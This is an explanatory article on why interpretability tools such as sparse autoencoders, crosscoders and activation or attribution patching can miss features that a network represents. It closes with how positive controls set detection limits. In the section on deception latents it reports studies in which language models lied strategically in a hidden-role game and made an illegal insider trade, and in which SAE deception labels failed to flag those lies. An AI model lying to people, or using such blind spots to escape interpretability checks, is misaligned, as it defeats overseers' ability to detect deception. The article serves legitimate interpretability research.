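Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries if their random starting weights differ. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which the overlap between runs was sometimes as low as 30% for standard SAEs. If a concept gets a latent in only 30% of runs, a researcher who searches one dictionary will miss it 70% of the time. Searching five independently trained dictionaries would reduce that to 17%. Searching more dictionaries would not help with a concept too rare or too faint for any dictionary of that size to capture.

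Song and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is avoidable. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one and averaged the similarity of the paired directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents instead of penalising activity, scored about 0.80 on language-model activations. In a small artificial problem with 16 known features, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 when their latents were matched to the true features, and standard SAEs scored 0.63.

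A score of 0.80 is a clear improvement, but two dictionaries with that score can still disagree on some concepts. If three-quarters of the latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.2, the average would be 0.80, and a quarter of each dictionary would have no real counterpart in the other. Even two SAEs that agree perfectly can both lack a concept, because they were trained with the same loss on the same text. Some disagreement may be harmless, since, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, SAEs can divide up a curved feature in many equally good ways.

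An SAE cannot learn a latent for something that never occurs in its training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with an SAE for Google's Gemma 2B that had 16,384 latents and had been trained on general web pages. They used a small sample of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from the same collection of web pages, then trained the SAE further on those tokens. For comparison, they trained another copy further on the whole collection.

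The team counted a word piece as covered if it was among the ten output tokens that at least one latent promoted most. The specialised SAE covered a clearly larger share of the word pieces that were rare in physics papers, many of which were physics terms. Both SAEs used the same language model, so the gaps in the general dictionary depended at least partly on the SAE's training. A researcher looking for a concept from a narrow field should check whether the SAE's training text covered that field.

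### Latents that stay silent when their concept is present

Even a latent with the right label may be inactive on examples that clearly fit the label. One reason is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. For example, a latent for words that start with S may be active on most such words but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" also encodes the word's first letter.

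The activity penalty explains why. Let "starts with S" contribute (1, 0) to the activation and let the word "short" contribute a further (0, 1), so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild it in two ways:

| Latents active on "short" | Activities | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" (1, 0) and a separate "short" (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One "short" latent along (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

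Both encodings reconstruct the activation exactly, but the sparsity penalty is 0.59λ lower with the single latent each time the word occurs. The SAE can still use the general latent for other words that start with S, so that latent comes to mean "starts with S, unless the word has its own latent".

Dorrell shows that this is a general property of the loss. If one feature occurs only when another is present, as "labrador" occurs only with "dog", an optimal dictionary cannot have two separate latents that are each active whenever their own feature is present. Training can use absorption to ensure that the two latents are never active together, or it can split the general concept into several specific ones. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet show this splitting. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has 11.

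Larger dictionaries are therefore better for only some searches. They can cover new concepts, as when Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest one. But a larger dictionary can also split a broad concept such as deception into many narrow ones, so that no single latent covers it. A researcher needs a large dictionary to find a rare concept but may do better with a small one when looking for a general concept.

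Absorption is hard to notice because it doesn't cause false alarms. If common words with their own latents make up 40% of occurrences of words starting with S, the general latent is active on at most 60% of those occurrences, yet every activation is correct. Inspecting the inputs on which the latent is most active would only confirm its label. Templeton and colleagues did this for four latents, using a language model to rate about 1,000 active examples of each. They found it harder to measure how reliably a latent responds to text that fits its description, partly because an unbiased sample of such text is difficult to generate. They did check that the Golden Gate Bridge latent was active on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

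A latent can also be inactive on inputs that fit its label because the label is wrong. One latent for Claude 3 Sonnet was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a piece of Python code. From this example alone, someone might reasonably have labelled it "spelling mistakes". But the latent was inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it was active on other programming errors, such as dividing by zero. Under that label, its inactivity on the English sentence would have looked like evidence that Claude does not notice misspellings in English text.

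Labels can also become inaccurate when the text changes. When Dorrell applied an SAE trained on web pages to computer code, a latent that had been active on islands and beaches was active on nested indentation. On web pages, no pair among 3,700 latents violated Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary, but some pairs did on code and on French and German Wikipedia. Researchers could use a test like this to detect when a dictionary does not suit their text.

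Finally, Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, point out that a latent can be inactive even when the input pushes it towards activity, because other active latents hold it below its threshold. Its activation is then zero, just as it is when the concept is absent.

### Lies without active deception latents

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether latents labelled for deception activate when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. They gave each model a transcript of six invented rounds and told it that it was the hidden leader of one team. The other players then asked which team it was on, and an honest answer would probably have lost it the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from two to 30.

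The researchers then used a public SAE to examine a Gemma model as it told such lies. Four latents had automatic labels that seemed relevant: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive in most of the examples. Only a latent labelled for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning latents up or down. They tested more than 100 latents related to deception, and the model continued to lie. Turning down latents for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the method could change its output in at least some cases.

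This is good evidence against using these labels as a lie detector, but much weaker evidence about whether the models represented their statements as lies, because each kind of miss described so far could explain the result. The four latents may respond to text about deception rather than to the act of deceiving. A more specific latent, perhaps for bluffing in games, may have absorbed the relevant cases. The SAE may have had no suitable latent, or the information may have been in the reconstruction error. It is also possible that the models treated their answers as moves in a game and did not represent them as lies.

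The active secrecy latent is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. The game is about secret roles, so the latent might be just as active when a player tells the truth. Researchers could check whether any latent distinguishes lies from honest answers by giving the same model the role of an honest player, for whom the same answer would be true.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared its SAE activations when it made the illegal trade with those when it refused. The two groups formed visibly different clusters in plots, which the researchers take as a sign that unlabelled activations contain a useful signal that the labels miss.

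However, the signal may not have been about ethics or deception. The latents that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "financial trading transactions", which suggests that they responded to the format or topic of the text. The researchers also selected the latents that differed most out of about 65,000, which would produce some apparent separation even from random noise. They describe their findings as preliminary, and both halves of the study support this.

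### Concepts wrongly reported as missing from one model

SAEs can also produce false absences when researchers compare two models. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, such as a base model and the chat model trained from it. Each latent has a single activity level but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activation. A latent's direction for the base model can have a length of almost zero even when the base model represents the concept, so this length alone doesn't show that the concept first appeared during chat training.

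*Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder et al., 2025) showed that this conclusion is often wrong, because the activity penalty can remove a direction that the base model does have. The calculation is the same as for faint concepts in an ordinary SAE. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the crosscoder's penalty is λ times the latent's activity times the sum of its two direction lengths. With the activity fixed at 1, the best length for each direction is the concept's strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. If λ = 0.4, the lengths are 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The concept would then appear exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

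A concept that is equally strong in both models can also look exclusive to one. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent that has a direction of length 1 in each model, or with two separate latents that each have a direction of length 1 in only one model. At an activity of 1, the penalty is 2λ in both cases, so it does not favor the shared latent. If the crosscoder learns the separate latents, a researcher who finds the one for the chat model may wrongly report that the concept is new.

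Minder and colleagues developed a check that measures how much of the base model's activations a supposedly chat-only latent can explain. They applied it to a standard crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that the two models shared many of these latents. They then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their total activity. This removes the pressure to shorten faint directions, and it favours one shared latent over two separate ones because the shared latent counts only once toward the limit. The new crosscoder had far fewer false absences and still found some concepts that seemed specific to the chat model, including several related to refusing requests.

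### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs can miss a concept in many ways, and large evaluations in 2025 seemed to show that they are of little use. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations, even when examples were scarce or labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. In response to such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

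Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these evaluations tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task, because the researchers named each concept in advance and SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, researchers have used them to find which properties of a news headline predict how many people click on it, and which concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

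Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results on known concepts to information lost in the reconstruction. This loss doesn't necessarily make a classifier trained on latents worse, because the remaining information may be easier to read, as it can be in a network's later layers. But results on the 113 tasks suggest that any gain in readability was usually too small to help. Peng and colleagues also mention newer studies in which SAEs did better on known concepts.

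A sparse autoencoder that reveals an unexpected concept is useful even if its dictionary lacks thousands of others. But when a search for a named concept finds nothing, the dictionary may be missing a concept that the network represents. If labelled examples of the concept are available, a probe on the original activations is usually the better test.

Probes can also help to explain why a dictionary has no latent for a concept. A researcher can train one probe on the activations and another of the same kind on the SAE's reconstructions:

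| Probe on activations | Probe on reconstructions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Several latents carry the concept together, or its latent has a misleading label |
| Succeeds | Fails | The concept is mostly in the reconstruction error |
| Fails | Fails | The concept is absent, or this kind of probe cannot read it |

If both probes succeeded, it would mean that the dictionary contained the missing 40% of London boroughs after all, in combinations of latents that the search was not designed to find.

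## Patching and ablation experiments that show no effect

Activation patching and ablation test whether a network's output depends on its activations, which probes and sparse autoencoders do not. If a researcher replaces the activations that seem to carry a feature and the output stays the same, the model may not use the feature there. The output may also stay the same because another part of the network supplied the same information, or because the replacement changed less than the researcher intended.

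### One patching experiment, step by step

Much of the evidence comes from a small task, indirect object identification. A language model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this well. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads and an MLP. The heads move information between token positions, and the MLP is a two-layer network that processes each position separately.

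Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested each head in this way:

1. Run the model on the sentence above, the clean prompt, and save the head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the book, so that the right answer is "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
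4. Compare the answers from the three runs.

A common metric for the comparison is the logit difference, here the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 in the patched run. The patch has restored 1.5 of the 6 points lost to the corruption, or 25%. A result near 0% is a null result for that head.

### Restoring and corrupting an activation

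A researcher can also do the reverse and copy a corrupted activation into a clean run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is enough to bring back the right answer, while corrupting it tests whether the model needs it to keep that answer.

Suppose the answer depends on two components, A and B. If they are connected by OR, the answer is right when at least one of them is clean, but if they are connected by AND, both must be clean.

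| A | B | Answer with OR | Answer with AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | right | right |
| corrupted | clean | right | wrong |
| clean | corrupted | right | wrong |
| corrupted | corrupted | wrong | wrong |

Suppose a model's answer depends on two components, A and B, where either is enough (OR) or both are needed (AND). In a clean run, corrupting A alone breaks the answer with AND but has no effect with OR, because B still supplies the answer. In a corrupted run, restoring A alone fixes the answer with OR but has no effect with AND, because B is still corrupted. If corrupting A has no effect, that shows only that the model doesn't need A while B is intact. If restoring A has no effect, that shows only that A is not enough by itself. In either case, the model may still use A.

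AND connections arise whenever a model has to combine two pieces of information. In a toy example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word stops the model from producing "Prize". Restoring the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back.

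Testing in both directions would find every component of a simple OR or AND, but it can miss components of other circuits. Suppose the answer is right whenever at least two of three components are clean. Corrupting one component in a clean run leaves two clean, so the answer stays right. Restoring one in a corrupted run makes only that one clean, so the answer stays wrong. Neither test shows an effect for any of the three components, although together they completely determine the answer.

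To find such components, researchers must change several at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In GPT-2 small, 11 heads can supply the name in the indirect-object task. The model has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of 11. Testing all the sets of 11 would take about 300,000 years at 1,000 sets per second.

### Heads that take over

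*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this task. Three of the 11 heads, the name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers knocked these out, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. Wang and colleagues named them backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the eight backup heads mask the effect of removing the three name movers. In the intact model, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing the name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

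A researcher who removed one head at a time would underestimate the importance of both groups. The name movers would seem unimportant because the backups replace them, and the backups because they do little until the name movers are gone. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component on any measure that uses only the component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model.

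One method identifies likely backup components without testing every combination. It measures the effect of ablating each component twice, once with a known group of important components in place and once without that group. The components whose effect grows most when the group is removed are the likely backups. For the 141 heads outside the group in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model.

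When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that had a similar effect on the output, the figure fell to about 40%. The method therefore depends on knowing the right group in advance, so it would not help a researcher whose first search found nothing.

### Repair in larger models and ordinary text

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts.

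McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the researcher ablates the layer and the later layers respond. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. They warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, so a small effect can wrongly suggest that a component is unimportant.

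Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same pattern for single heads on general text. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B across a million tokens. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired the other 0.3. Repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the ablation improved the model's prediction.

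Some of this repair requires no other component to do anything new. Before computing its logits, a model divides its final activation by a number S that is proportional to the activation's size. Removing a head that strongly favours the right token usually makes the activation smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If L is the original logit and d is the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

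(S/S′ − 1)L − (S/S′)d

Ablating an attention head can change the scale that the model's final normalization divides by, which can hide part of the head's effect. Suppose a logit is 15, the head directly contributes 0.5 of it, and the scale before ablation is 2% larger than the scale after. Removing the head's contribution leaves 14.5, but dividing by the smaller scale raises this to 14.79. The logit falls by only 0.21, so the change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough. Researchers can prevent it by keeping the scale fixed during the ablation.

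### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component reads this signal and subtracts 0.7. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The later component seems to have repaired 0.7 of the loss, but it has only stopped opposing a signal that is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

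To test this idea, researchers changed a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four open models whether statements were true, and in each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then set these neurons to different activation levels, called doses. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation for the statement, −1 is its activation for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between them.

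If a later component were a backup that switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise past some dose. A counterweight's contribution should change in proportion to the dose, along a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × dose

where γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of them the slope was negative, and in the other 16 the direction reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at doses between them fairly well. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

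This is good evidence that many apparent repairs are counterweights, but it does not show that all of them are. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they raise or lower the logits of words for truth or falsity, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not fit the rule. An experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), which removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, also points to more than one mechanism. The response of the backup heads grew, while the heads that suppress copying lost almost all of their suppression. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so those backup heads probably react to some other consequence of the removal.

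A researcher can detect a component that opposes the answer while the rest of the model is intact, because ablating it raises the answer's logit. Ablating a dormant backup has no such effect until another component fails.

The dose scale also explains why one kind of ablation may have no detectable effect when another has a large one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement (a dose of 1) and 2 for the matching false one (a dose of −1). Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, well beyond its value for the false statement. Setting it to the average over some dataset, say 5.5, gives a dose of 0.75. This moves the neuron only an eighth of the way from true to false, so an effect that would be obvious after a full swap could be too small to distinguish from noise.

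### How much of the effect remains visible

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backups usually make up for only part of a component's lost effect. If the backups restore 70% of it, as McGrath and colleagues found, the other 30% remains. A few components typically matter far more than the rest, so the remaining effect is often enough to identify them.

The reply works for large effects that researchers measure precisely, but it is less reassuring for smaller ones. The number of prompts needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so if an experiment shows only 0.3 of a component's true effect, detecting it with the same sensitivity takes about 11 times as many prompts. A fixed threshold can also exclude the component. If a study counts only components that change the logit difference by at least 5%, one with a true effect of 20% would still pass at 6%,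 but one with a true effect of 15% would fail at 4.5%.

The 70% figure is also an average for the middle layers of one model. Rushing and Nanda note that repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts. Studies that search for a particular feature often use such sets.

### Prompts that do not differ in the feature

A patch can only transfer something that differs between its two prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for patching along a direction v of length 1. If h_A and h_B are the activations for two prompts, and p_A and p_B are their projections onto v, then copying from A into B gives

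h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

If the two projections are equal, the patch changes nothing, however important v is to the model. If they differ, the patch can still have no effect when no later part of the network responds to v.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Components that represent which leader the prompt names have different activations in the two runs. Components that represent that the prompt is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, have nearly the same activations in both, so patching them would show no effect even if the model could not answer without them. Similarly, patching between two lies on different subjects could not locate a feature for lying.

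Even within one task, the result can depend on which word the experimenter corrupts. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average across heads. When they corrupted the second "John" in the indirect-object task, they detected at most one of the three name movers, whether they measured probability or logit difference. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names instead, almost every version of the method detected all three.

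### How researchers corrupt the prompt

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its words, instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16. With replacement, there was hardly any peak, and across settings it was between a fifth and a half as high as with noise. Researchers could conclude that these layers do or do not play a special role in recalling facts, depending on how they corrupted the prompts. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement, but they do not claim that the results with noise are false.

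Noise can also hide the effect of a component that matters. One group of attention heads in GPT-2 small directs the name mover heads away from the repeated name. Restoring this group brought back the full logit difference after a word replacement, but only 49% of it after noise.

On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average of 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the other, and restoring the directing heads did not bring back the normal pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise had also corrupted other information that the name movers need. If so, the name movers need both that information and the directing heads' output (an AND connection), so restoring the directing heads alone could not be enough.

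Too little noise can leave a patch with nothing to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model may still give the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than usual.

### Metrics near their limits

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and ablating a component lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 2. If the difference falls from 8 to 6, the probability of the right answer falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%. The ablation changes the logit difference equally in both cases, but a researcher who measured probability would see almost no effect when the model is confident. Accuracy is even less sensitive, because it changes only when the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

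The same problem occurs when the probability is near zero. GPT-2 small has two negative name movers, heads that make the right name less likely. In Zhang and Nanda's word-replacement experiment, the corrupted run gave the original name an average probability of only 0.03. Patching in the clean output of one negative head lowered this by 0.022, or nearly three-quarters. Zhang and Nanda required a fall of at least 0.027, so they did not detect the head. They detected it when they measured logit difference, which has no lower limit.

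### Patches smaller than the feature

A patch may also cover too little of a distributed feature. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model classifies statements as true or false by adding up the activations of 100 weakly informative neurons. Patching one neuron moves the sum by only 1% of the difference between true and false statements on average, while patching all 100 moves it the whole way. Similarly, if a model has copied information to five token positions and can use any of them, corrupting one leaves four intact.

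When Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs in GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, they found only a weak peak. Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggest that neighbouring layers may perform part of the computation jointly, or that a larger patch keeps corrupted information from flowing between them. Because joint patches can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is, they recommend starting with single layers and using larger patches when the single-layer effects are small.

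A finer patch that finds an effect is not always more trustworthy than a coarse one that finds nothing. Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction can produce an effect that patching the whole component does not. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. The first number distinguishes the prompts, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second number, but it is 0 for both prompts. Replacing B's entire output with A's changes only the first number, so it has no effect.

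Now suppose the researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The formula gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it didn't have for either prompt, and the model's answer may change. As with steering that works where decoding fails, the intervention has made the model do something it wasn't doing before.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small. Patching it changed the output as if the direction encoded the names' positions in the sentence, although the MLP as a whole contributed very little to the task. They acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real encodings whose effects normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely. If they are right, the null result for the whole MLP reflected what the model does more accurately than the effect of patching the direction did.

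### Attribution patching

Patching every component separately takes at least one run per component, which is too expensive for many searches in large models. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Let g be the gradient of the metric with respect to an activation, which gives the metric's slope for each number in that activation. Let δ be the change that the patch would make. The estimated effect is

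g · δ

and one backward pass through the network provides the gradients for all components at once. The estimate is exact if the metric changes along a straight line, but it can be far too small where the network is saturated, meaning that small changes to the activation have almost no effect.

Suppose the metric is the sigmoid function σ(x) and x is 10. The output is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.000045. If a patch sets x to 0, the change estimated from the gradient is 10 × 0.000045, or about 0.0005. The output actually falls from 0.99995 to 0.5, a change roughly 1,000 times as large. A researcher who relied on the gradient would dismiss a component that controls half the range of the output.

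Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component, meaning how quickly its slope changes. Across three models, the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the component's curvature made them worse.

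Zhang and Wang therefore add a term for the full network's curvature:

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. They also divide the size of the second term by that of the first to get a reliability score. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

In the sigmoid example, the second term is about 0.0023, five times the original estimate, so the score correctly flags the estimate as unreliable. But adding the term raises the estimate only to 0.0027, because the curvature at 10 is little help in predicting the curve near 0. Splitting the patch into five equal steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one gives 0.45, close to the true change of 0.5.

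Zhang and Wang tested both corrections against real patching. For the five components with the largest true effects, they calculated the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
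| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The five-step correction nearly eliminated the error for two of the models on the indirect-object task. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps helped little. In the corrupted prompts for that task, a random token replaced the third token, which may have caused larger or less regular changes than swapping one name for another. In that setting, a small estimated effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, even after correction.

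One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words shows how such errors can produce false null results. The head had the seventh-largest effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 would have discarded it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested warning level of 0.3, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

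The score lets researchers correct only the doubtful estimates. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, correcting the components with a score of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. But the score misses some errors. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components but missed 11% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

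Both the estimates and the corrections apply to one component at a time. Estimating the effect of a joint patch would require an extra term for every pair of components. These methods would still understate a name mover's importance, because they approximate an experiment in which its backups can compensate for it.

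## Controls that make a null result informative

A researcher can check whether a failed search could have found a feature by running the same search on cases where the feature is known to be present. This is called a positive control, and the share of these cases in which the search succeeds estimates the search's sensitivity.

### From a claim to a detection limit

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model represents whether a text is sarcastic. A failed search can set a limit on that representation if the researcher takes these steps:

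1. State the encoding under test, for example "layer 20 encodes sarcasm as a direction at the last token".
2. Run a positive control at the same layer and position, by training the same kind of probe on a property that the model almost certainly encodes there, such as the language of the text.
3. Plant signals of different strengths. For each strength, choose half the texts at random, shift their activations along some direction, and check whether a newly trained probe can tell the two halves apart.
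4. Find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest strength at which the search succeeds 80% of the time.
5. Report the null result together with that limit.

A positive control with a real feature shows that the search can work at the layer and position being tested. But researchers usually pick an obvious feature, and a probe that easily detects French may still miss faint sarcasm. Researchers can also plant signals and vary their strength to test whether the search detects weak ones.

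The size of the test set gives a first estimate of the weakest signal the test can detect. Suppose the researcher tests the probe on 400 texts, half of them sarcastic. A probe that has learned nothing gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the researcher must count only scores above 54.1% as detections. A probe with a true accuracy of 56.2% scores above this threshold 80% of the time. The best possible probe has that accuracy if the average activations for sarcastic and sincere texts are 0.31 standard deviations apart. With 1,600 texts, the required accuracy falls to 53.1% and the required separation to 0.16 standard deviations.

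A trained probe needs a larger separation because it must learn the direction from limited data. The calculation leaves out this loss, but the researcher can account for it by planting signals before training the probe. If these tests give a detection limit of 0.5 standard deviations, the researcher can report that a linear probe at this position found no direction for sarcasm and would have found a separation of that size 80% of the time. The experiment supports this claim, but not the much broader claim that the model does not represent sarcasm.

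An estimate of sensitivity is itself uncertain. A search that finds all of ten planted signals could have a sensitivity as low as 74%, because a search with that sensitivity would still find all ten 5% of the time. Raising this lower limit to 95% requires finding 59 planted signals out of 59.

### Known features that score no better than random ones

A positive control at a different layer or position can be misleading. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found this in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, while studying how models refuse harmful requests. One test measured whether a direction, such as the one separating refusals from compliance, lies within a three-dimensional subspace of moral directions. The score is 1 for a direction inside the subspace and 0 for one at right angles to it.

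Reblitz-Richardson ran this test on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, at the special token just before the model's reply. As a positive control, the test included moral directions held out from the set that defined the subspace. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the chance threshold of 0.557. Only 5% of random directions scored above that threshold when drawn to vary in the same way as the model's activations. Because the test did not detect known moral directions, a low score for the refusal direction would have been no evidence that refusal was unrelated to morality at that token.

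The reason is that the activations at this token vary along only a few directions. The participation ratio measures how many:

PR = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes of the activations. Ten axes with equal variance give a ratio of 10, but if one axis has a variance of 91 and the other nine have 1 each, the ratio is only 1.2. At the token before OLMo's reply it was 14.7. In a space with D equally used dimensions, a random direction typically scores about √(3/D) on a three-dimensional subspace, which is 0.45 for D = 14.7 but 0.03 for D = 4,096. Unrelated directions therefore overlap heavily at this token by accident. At positions in the text of the request, where the activations used more dimensions, the moral directions did pass the check.

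The token before the reply had a low participation ratio in all four models that Reblitz-Richardson tested. The positive control still passed in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where the moral directions scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.48. A low ratio is therefore a reason to check a position, but the positive control shows whether the test works there.

Even the comparison with random directions can fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the numbers in each activation accounted for 59% of the variance. Random directions that varied in the same way nearly all lined up with it, which raised the threshold to 0.92. Rescaling all the numbers to the same variance can fix this, but it can also erase real differences between them. Reblitz-Richardson tested the refusal direction with two reasonable fixes, and the results were inconclusive because they conflicted. After rescaling, the direction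 scored above the controls (0.20 against 0.10), but after removing the dominant numbers instead, it scored below them (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55).

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the refusal direction directly with the direction for the model's moral judgment. In OLMo, their cosine similarity was 0.10, well below the chance threshold of 0.41. This shows only that the two directions are not unusually similar. Reblitz-Richardson interprets it as active separation, which is too strong a conclusion because, if the similarities of random directions are roughly normally distributed around zero, more than a third of them would be 0.10 or smaller.

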